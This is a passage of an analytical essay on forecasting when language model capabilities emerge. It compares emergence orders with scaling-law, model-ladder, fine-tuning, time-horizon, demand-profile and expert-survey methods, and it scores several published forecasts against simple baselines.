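Liu and colleagues predicted entire learning curves for composite tasks, rather than only comparing orders. They first represented each task as a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the network is doing when it performs the task. For most models, they computed this vector by prompting the network with the task, taking its internal state at one layer just before it answered, and averaging that state over the prompts it answered correctly.

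They then held out one composite task at a time and measured how similar its vector was to those of the other tasks. The similarity, or kernel, is

K = exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between two vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1. The prediction for the held-out task at each checkpoint is a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at the same checkpoint:

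predicted accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, with weights w = (K + λI)⁻¹k.

Here K is the table of similarities among the other tasks, k lists their similarities to the held-out task, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that stops the weights from becoming extreme. Inverting the table corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical tasks don't count twice.

For example, suppose there are only two other tasks, whose similarity to each other is 0.2, and the held-out task has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.3 to the second. If λ is negligible, the weights are 0.875 and 0.125. At a checkpoint where the model scores 80% on the first task and 40% on the second, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

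In practice the weights are harder to interpret. For six of the nine models, σ is so large that any two tasks have a similarity of about 0.85 or more. The method then behaves more like ordinary linear regression on the vectors than like an average of close neighbours, and some weights can be negative.

Across the nine models, the average R² for 26 held-out composite tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, and the average error from 7 to 20 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues predicted from the simple tasks alone, the error rose by 13.5 points on average, from about 11 to 24. They take this as evidence that composite tasks share something that their components lack.

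Liu and colleagues calculate R² as a squared correlation, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are because it ignores the height and scale of the curve. A prediction that was always half the true accuracy would score a perfect 1. When they switched to simple tasks only, R² rose for Pythia 410M and OLMo-2 13B, although the error grew from 20 to 30 points for Pythia and from 10 to 24 for OLMo-2.

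A shared upward trend can produce a high value too. For the two invented tasks whose learning curves crossed at 132 billion tokens, using one curve to predict the other over 20 evenly spaced checkpoints up to a trillion tokens gives a squared correlation of 0.95 and an average error of 13 points. Curves that start to rise at very different times would match less well, but the example suggests that an average curve would also predict fairly well. Liu and colleagues don't report that baseline or how well the curves of a composite's own components predict the composite's curve, so readers can't tell how much the vectors add.

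### Is it a forecast?

To predict accuracy on a held-out task at a given checkpoint, the method needs the other tasks' accuracies at that same checkpoint. For a prediction at 500 billion tokens, someone has to train the model that far and test it on the other tasks, and by then they could test it on the held-out task too.

The vectors are an even bigger obstacle. They are averaged only over prompts that the model answers correctly, so they can't be computed for a held-out task until some checkpoint can do it at least some of the time. Liu and colleagues are right that they never use the held-out task's learning curve to fit the prediction, but their result is closer to filling in a missing row of a table than to forecasting.

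Other choices also make the problem easier. Liu and colleagues left out the reversal tasks, which stayed flat. A real forecaster wouldn't have known that they would, and would have been wrong if they predicted a rise. Liu and colleagues also compared the predictions with smoothed curves, which removes some of the noise that a forecaster would face. Tasks closely related to the held-out task also stay in the comparison set. For example, the method can use the curve for translating French into lower-case English to predict the curve for translating French into English capitals, which was one of the best-predicted tasks, with an R² of 0.99. The large loss of accuracy without the composite tasks may partly reflect the loss of these related tasks. Holding out all the tasks that involve French translation at once would be a better test.

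A forecaster could still use this work to make a true forecast by computing the weights in an older model that has learned the composite task, applying them to the consensus curves for the other tasks, and shifting the result to match the new model's pace. This would test whether the relationships between tasks carry over from one model to another, which the held-out predictions don't test.

### Leakage

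Leakage occurs when information about the outcome gets into the forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many forms of leakage make it hard to trust claims about how well language models predict world events. For emergence orders, the most obvious form is using later models to "predict" earlier ones. For example, a consensus order that includes OLMo-3 can't show how well anyone could have forecast OLMo-2.

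The choice of tasks can also leak the target's results into the forecast. If researchers look at those results and keep only the tasks the target learned, they no longer have to forecast whether each task will emerge. They should choose the tasks before testing the target, using only earlier models.

Thresholds can leak the target's results into the forecast in subtler ways. Researchers who try several thresholds and report the one with the highest agreement have fitted the forecast to the answer. A relative threshold always leaks because it uses the target's best accuracy, and a rule that checks the end of the run leaks too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* counts a skill as having emerged only if the model still has it at the final checkpoint, then searches backwards for the first success. This definition is sensible for describing a finished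 run, and the researchers checked that models in their experiments didn't lose skills again. But a forecaster can't apply it in the middle of training, and some skills do fade. Howe found that Pythia 70M partly lost its ability to continue repeated text late in training.

Leaving out earlier models whose order differs from the target's, or picking the family whose order happens to fit best, would also inflate any score. Comparing many kinds of internal signal on the same runs has the same effect. One signal that Howe tested appeared to predict an ability 34,200 steps ahead, but on new runs it predicted the ability in networks that never acquired it.

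The remedy is to settle the whole forecast before the results exist. Howe put his alarm rule and date ranges in a public code repository, then trained new models with settings he had not used before. On two new setups, the ranges contained the true date in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs. After he replaced the fixed gap with a fraction of training time, the revised rule worked for all five runs at a new learning rate. Each test was small, and the time stamps come from his own repository, not an independent registry.

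### The test that is still missing

Howe forecasts when one ability emerges, not the order in which many emerge. No published study seems to have built a consensus order from earlier language models, fixed it in advance and scored it against a later model. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to monitor whether a model in training is ahead of or behind schedule, but they compare pairs of finished models and don't score such a forecast.

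Their newest model, OLMo-3 7B, gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. It came out in 2025, after the other nine, and its order correlates with theirs at 0.82 on average. The correlation is 0.92 to 0.93 with Crystal and the two larger OLMo-2 models, but only 0.70 to 0.75 with the three smallest models. A forecaster who had relied on earlier models of similar size would therefore have done well by this measure. The estimate is optimistic, though, because it includes tasks that neither model learned and covers the whole list at once, including the easy tasks at the start.

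A stricter version would use the nine earlier models to set the consensus, show the forecaster OLMo-3's results only up to, say, 100 billion tokens, and score the forecasts for tasks OLMo-3 had not yet learned against each simple alternative. This would take little computing because Liu and colleagues have released their data. But the results are already public, so this could only be a trial run, and a real test would need a model whose checkpoints nobody has evaluated yet.

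## Rival forecasts and how they have done

An emergence order gives only the sequence in which capabilities appear. Most other methods fit a curve to the performance of existing models and extend it to predict a score, a scale or a date. Researchers have tested several of these methods on models left out of the fitting, so their errors on those models are known.

### One benchmark from the others

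A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its scale. Fitting one takes models of several sizes, and most developers release only three to five. Pooling models from different developers gives more data points, but some developers train much more capable models than others with the same compute.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, solve this by replacing compute with the models' scores on standard tests. They took 77 open base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an overall average, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation,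 and three together account for about 97%.

The forecast for another task is

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))),

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the three combinations. Ruan and colleagues estimate the constants from weaker models and use them to predict the accuracy of stronger ones. They usually fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested it on 30 models trained with more. On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including word unscrambling and questions in Persian, the forecasts had much smaller errors than curves based on training compute or model size. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the forecasts held up.

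The method needs models that succeed at the task at least occasionally. Ruan and colleagues often got good forecasts from models only slightly above chance, but small changes in such models' scores can change a forecast a lot. If accuracy follows an S-curve, and one model scores 5% and another with twice the compute scores 10%, the curve reaches 80% at 28 times the larger model's compute. If the smaller model had scored 4%, the forecast would be 13 times. Ruan and colleagues reduce this problem by using dozens of models.

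The other limitation is that the method uses the new model's own scores on other benchmarks, so the model must already exist. The method is useful when the target task is expensive to test. For example, Ruan and colleagues used weaker models and cheap benchmarks to predict GPT-4's performance on two tests of AI agents. But developers can't use the method to predict what a model will do before they train it, unless they can also predict its benchmark scores.

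Training models on the test tasks during post-training can make their performance look more predictable than it is, according to 2024 work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

### Ladders of small models

Developers can forecast a large model's performance before training it by training small models with the same design and data. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tests.

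They first fitted a formula that predicts the loss on each test's correct answers from the number of parameters and training tokens. They then fitted an S-curve that predicts accuracy from that loss, using about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models. The 16 small models together took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models. The 13-billion-parameter target took about 200 times as much compute as the largest run among the small models, so its forecast is a long extrapolation.

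The forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Bhagia and colleagues don't compare these errors with those of a simple guess, but their results make that comparison possible. One such guess could be that the 13-billion model gets the same scores as the 7-billion model.

| Test | Observed score, 13 billion | Ladder forecast | Error | Copy of the 7-billion score | Error |
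|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.6 | 51.3 | 0.3 | 49.0 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 83.2 | 85.3 | 2.1 | 81.3 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 63.8 | 52.7 | 11.1 | 61.9 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 87.2 | 77.2 | 10.0 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| PIQA | 83.0 | 82.1 | 0.9 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.1 | 77.6 | 3.5 | 72.6 | 1.5 |
| Social IQa | 61.6 | 59.9 | 1.7 | 59.9 | 1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.6 | 44.9 | 3.7 | 49.4 | 0.8 |
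| Mean | | | 4.2 | | 1.8 |

The ladder forecasts worse than copying, with a skill score of −1.4 against it. Copying also ranks the tests better, putting 26 of the 28 pairs in the right order, compared with 24 for the ladder. But the comparison is a little unfair, because training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 30 times as much compute as the whole ladder, and the ladder is meant for people who haven't yet used that much.

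The small models must already perform above chance. Bhagia and colleagues chose a format in which the model scores each answer separately, because models can't pick a lettered option from a list until they have several billion parameters. They also left out two tests on which the ladder models did not improve steadily with scale. The reported errors therefore apply to the tasks that are easiest to forecast, those that small models can do and on which performance improves with scale.

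### Fine-tuning to bring emergence forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, study the harder case in which every available model performs at chance. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability emerge earlier, and more fine-tuning data makes it emerge earlier still. Snell and colleagues measure this effect with different amounts of data, then extrapolate to almost no data to estimate when the ability will emerge in models that see only a few examples in their prompt.

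Like Du and colleagues, they measure scale by pretraining loss. They model accuracy as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the loss, B is accuracy before emergence, A is the slope after it, and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. They then let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

For example, suppose α is 1 and the task emerges at a loss of 2.30 with 1,000 examples and 2.15 with 100. Each tenfold cut in data then lowers the emergence point by 0.15, so the forecast for a prompt with 10 examples is a loss of 2.00.

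Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion versions. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 units of loss of the true emergence point. They then dropped the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked.

| Test | Compute at emergence, relative to the compute of the best model used for the forecast |
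|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size, because loss falls slowly with scale. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model almost always failed. They forecast that the task would emerge at a loss 0.15 lower, which they convert to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. If a loss difference of 0.15 corresponds to a factor of nearly five in model size, an error of 0.1 could correspond to a factor of two or three. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta did not train a larger Llama 2 model.

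Snell and colleagues compare versions of their formula with each other, but not with a simple guess, such as that a task will emerge at twice the compute of the best available model. That guess would have been about right for CoLA and CommonsenseQA, and too early by only about one doubling for the other two tasks. Their method still has an advantage over the guess, because it can rank tasks or training datasets. It correctly forecast that MMLU would emerge at a higher loss in the second version of OpenLLaMA than in the first, which had different training data.

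Of these methods, only this one has forecast emergence for tasks on which all the models in the fit were at chance. It still needs models that succeed after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may not help enough with tasks that combine many skills. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold range in compute with that of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute but covered only capabilities that had already emerged.

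### Counting rare successes

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure such low success rates with a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to each question until the model has passed r times and records the number of attempts, K. Forecasters can then plot the success rate against scale and extend the curve.

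Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation, which makes the estimates noisy. If r is 1, the obvious estimate of the success rate, 1/K, is too high on average because an early lucky pass raises it so much. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it averages about 9 in 10,000. If r is 2, the estimate 1/(K − 1) is right on average, but at that true rate it takes about 20,000 attempts per question.

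The method works even if no model is good at the task, as long as some models succeed occasionally. It also works only if random guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice and true-or-false tests. An emergence order can include these tests, as long as the threshold is well above chance.

### Reading along with an expert

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run the model on an expert's solution to a problem instead of asking it to solve the problem. They record the probabilities it gives for the next token at each point in the solution. A model that couldn't find the solution may still give a high probability to the right next step. From these probabilities they calculate 80 measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, with more weight on common tokens.

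They tested whether the measures could rank 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They learned how to combine the measures on four benchmarks and then ranked the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. (This matches the 0.81 in Liu and colleagues' study only by coincidence, because Patel and colleagues ranked models on a task and Liu and colleagues ranked tasks within a model.)

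They also used the measures to forecast the accuracy of OLMo-3 7B on ten easier benchmarks. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the scores at 1.4 million steps.

| Forecast based on | Mean error (percentage points) | Benchmarks on which it was the most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities on expert solutions | 2.4 | 5 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 3 |
| Training compute | 5.5 | 2 |

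Patel and colleagues' method has a skill of 0.56 against the compute curve. They describe it as comparable even where another method did better, but on some benchmarks it was much worse. On ARC-Easy its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss curve, and on OpenBookQA it was 6.9 points, compared with practically zero for the compute curve. All the results come from one training run, so which method does best on a particular benchmark may be mostly luck.

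The ranking doesn't require any tested model to succeed at the task, but it does require written solutions. In the ranking experiment, strong open models served as the experts who wrote them. A task that neither people nor models can do would have no solutions to read.

### When the curve is wrong

All these methods assume that performance follows a regular curve, and it often doesn't. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on laws that predict task performance from pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

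One response is to forecast without assuming a particular curve shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on the past accuracies and losses of open models, that predicts a new model's later accuracy. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, a skill of 0.44. It also worked on model families and tasks outside its training data. But its predictions use the accuracy the model has reached so far, which is less informative if it is still at chance.

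Another response is to forecast only the loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with 4 million parameters, but only if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law. With 256, they fitted a law to models of up to 34 million parameters that accurately predicted the loss at 268 million. When they extrapolated much further, estimates from equally large samples of runs diverged widely.

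Turning a loss forecast into a capability forecast requires knowing each task's loss threshold, which can change with the training data. Lourie and colleagues therefore conclude that small experiments can help choose between model designs but are limited in predicting the effects of changing the data.

Their results also give reason for caution about emergence orders taken from small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model may therefore show a different order from a larger one, even if size itself makes no difference. None of the comparisons of emergence orders has tested this.

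### A dated forecast that has come due

In February 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which forecast the benchmark scores of AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The paper forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of them by January 2026.

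One forecast predicts a future model's benchmark score from its release date alone. It uses a straight line fitted from release dates to Elo scores in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models, and an S-curve fitted from Elo scores to benchmark scores. Fitting the S-curve requires some models that already succeed on the benchmark, and the best agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, had solved 62.2% of the problems.

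They chose this approach from six, which they tested on 38 models and six other benchmarks. They fitted each approach to the older models and used it to forecast the newer ones. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
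| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first component of benchmark scores | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Forecasts based on the first component, a method Pimpale and colleagues borrowed from Ruan and colleagues, did slightly better than forecasts based on Elo. Pimpale and colleagues still preferred Elo because nearly every leading model has an Elo score. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts nearly a year ahead.

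At the start of 2026, the best score was 80.9%. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* reported it as a record when the model came out in November 2025, and OpenAI still gave 80.9% as the top score in late February 2026. The forecast was about six points too high. A forecast of no change from 62.2% would have been almost 19 points too low, so the forecast had a skill of 0.67. The skill would be a little lower if another agent had already beaten 62.2% in February 2025. This is a good result, but it is only one forecast for one benchmark.

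Apollo Research had warned that the forecast might be too low because it didn't account for models that do more computation when answering. It probably was too low for agents with simple software around the model. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% for these agents, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% in tests by Epoch AI, a research institute. This is only a rough check, because Epoch runs the benchmark with its own software, which differs from Apollo's.

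*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends that developers stop using the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues' S-curve assumes a maximum of 100%. An agent relying on skill alone may therefore have been unable to reach their forecast of 87%, or another forecast of 90% by around March 2026.

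OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked into some models' training data, which could raise their scores above what their skill alone would earn. Faulty tests have the opposite effect, so it's hard to tell how much of the six-point error came from misjudging the agents' abilities. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". An emergence order built on the same benchmark would have had the same problem, since a task with faulty tests can appear to emerge late or never.

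### What an order adds

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a method by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that predicts later emergent abilities from simpler tasks that correlate strongly with them. Of the rival methods, this may be the most similar to an emergence order. An order also uses simpler tasks to predict later abilities, but more crudely, because it doesn't measure how strongly any two tasks are related.

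| | Emergence order | Rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One emergence point per task from each of a few earlier models | 16 training runs for a ladder, or scores from a dozen or more models for Ruan and colleagues' method |
| Curve fitting | None | Nearly always, and the curve may not fit |
| Comparison across unlike tasks | Translation, word puzzles and arithmetic share one list | Most methods need a separate fit for each task |
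| Tasks on which the new model is still at chance | Ranks them if earlier models learned them | Difficult, except by fine-tuning |
| Tasks that no model has learned | Nothing to go on | Fine-tuning can give a forecast |
| Dates or scales | None, unless the forecaster adds earlier models' dates and the new model's pace | Yes, from several methods |
| Expected scores | None | Yes, from most methods |
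| Probabilities | None | Ranges from Snell and colleagues and from Pimpale and colleagues |
| Forecasts fixed before the results | None published | Ruan and colleagues' 20 newer models and Apollo Research's forecasts for 2026 |

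## Forecasting capabilities that no model has yet shown

An observed emergence order can't rank the tasks that every model fails. These tasks are censored in every run, so they tie for last, and the record doesn't show which one a model will learn first. Extrapolating from smaller models helps only if those models sometimes succeed, or can after fine-tuning. Otherwise the forecaster has to rank the tasks by something other than models' results, such as how long they take people or when experts expect them to be solved. Forecasters can still check this kind of ranking against tasks that all models once failed and some have since learned.

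### How long a task takes a person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

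METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(β × log₂(t/h))),

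where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

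A forecaster can rank tasks by how long they take people, even if no model has solved any of them. But the curve describes averages, and results on individual tasks differ widely from it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

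The slope of the curve gives a rough idea of how often ranking tasks by human time would give the wrong order. Suppose a model either always solves a task or never does, so the gradual fall in success comes entirely from differences between tasks of the same length. Suppose also that these differences follow the same distribution at every length. For two tasks picked at random, the one that takes people less time then emerges first with the following probability.

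| How much longer the other task takes people | Shorter task emerges first |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 60% |
| 4 times | 69% |
| 10 times | 79% |
| 100 times | 94% |

If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for models, human time would always give the right order. GPT-5 was consistent on about two-thirds of the tasks, so its results lie between these extremes but closer to the table.

Human time seems least useful for predicting the difficulty of short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both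 are tenfold increases. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, a ranking by human time would be little better than a random one.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that stretches every human time by the same factor does not change the ranking of tasks. It would be worse if METR's stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

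### The kind of work

Human time is most likely to fail as a predictor of model success when comparing different kinds of task. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, because human time then predicts success too weakly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some spatial puzzles take people very little time but are hard for models, while models quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

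The same problem shows up in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied much more between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of that variation may come from length, if monitoring tasks are shorter. Still, a forecast based on the kind of work would probably be more accurate than one based only on length.

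*BRIDGE* (2026) is meant to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. It estimates a task's difficulty from the performance of many models, then converts this into human time using tasks for which both are known. The method is cheaper, but it can't rank tasks that every model fails.

### When the longest tasks run out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that models failed. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model's horizon. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

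*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of evaluations published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would be able to finish tasks that take a month of work (160 hours) after about seven months, and tasks that take a year (2,000 hours) after about 20. With the seven-month doubling time from 2025, the order would be the same, but the waits would be 14 and 39 months.

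However, Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people will spend a month on a test task so that METR can time them. As tasks get longer, a ranking by human time depends more on opinions of how long the tasks would take.

The new suite also includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, so if the order depended only on human time, models should have learned to do it long ago. One explanation is that reinforcement learning has brought large gains where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder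 to apply where it can't. How easy a task is to check may therefore affect the order as much as how long the task takes a person.

Forecasts of the horizon have mostly been too low. Cotra predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she judged her forecasts much too conservative. A working week is close to her 80th percentile, although the November figure comes from a different set of tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours.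 METR added that model to its chart in May, before the survey closed.

Naam mainly objects that these horizons are too long as a guide to real work. He estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for flawed tasks and tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each project, and an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is growing. It also varies with the kind of work, so it could easily change the forecast order of tasks as well as the dates.

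### Rating what a task demands

Human time reduces difficulty to one number, but a task can be hard in several ways. Zhou and colleagues rate each kind of difficulty separately in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their question bank, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), draws on 63 existing tasks. A language model rates each question using 18 written rubrics, covering demands such as reasoning, attention and subject knowledge, generally on a scale from 0 to 5. The result is a demand profile, which lists what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026).

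The researchers then run a model on the question bank and record which questions it gets right. They train a small program, called an assessor, to predict success from the demand profile, and apply it to questions the model hasn't seen. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs a baseline too, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that gets 80% of the questions right.

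The 88% also applies to new questions put to existing models. Forecasting what a future model will learn requires guessing how its abilities will grow. Suppose today's best model can handle level 3 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge. Task A needs level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in knowledge, while task B needs level 2 in reasoning and level 5 in knowledge. If reasoning improves by one level a year and knowledge by one level every two years, A emerges after one year and B after two. If knowledge improves faster than reasoning, B emerges first.

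The order of some pairs doesn't depend on this guess. If the ratings are right, a task C that needs level 4 in reasoning and level 5 in knowledge can't emerge before A or B, whichever ability grows faster. Demand profiles therefore give a partial order, as composition does, and they can do so for tasks that no model has solved. The assessor's numerical predictions are less reliable for those tasks, because its training data contain no successes at those levels. Researchers could test the method by rating tasks that all the models of 2024 failed and checking whether later models learned them in the predicted order.

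### Asking experts

The largest collection of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions hardly changed, which makes the answers comparable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the latest round, in which 2,778 researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so the results probably don't reflect only the views of enthusiasts.

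Ordering the milestones from these answers takes some judgement. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a continuous curve to each response and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve choices. The combined curves can cross, as learning curves can. If experts give one milestone a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060, and another a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2040, the order depends on which probability is used.

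The median respondent to the 2016 survey expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in about six years, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for university students, in about 34. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. No robot seems to have convincingly matched a shop worker at folding by then. The same respondents expected AI to write a good school essay more than 20 years before it wrote a bestselling book, and essays did come first. The experts correctly ordered two writing tasks of very different difficulty, but they got the order of mathematics and housework wrong.

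Shorter forecasts have a similar weakness. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also evaluates forecasts for 2025. Scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench rose faster than forecasters expected on average, while two of the organisation's own staff expected too much progress on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. Errors in opposite directions can reverse the predicted order in which capabilities emerge.

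### One capability as a warning of another

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions each one triggers. Some frameworks use one capability as a warning of a more dangerous one. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The policy treated this ability as a step towards models that could replace a junior researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. This forecast assumes an emergence order, and it is useful only if that order is right and there is enough time between the two capabilities to prepare.

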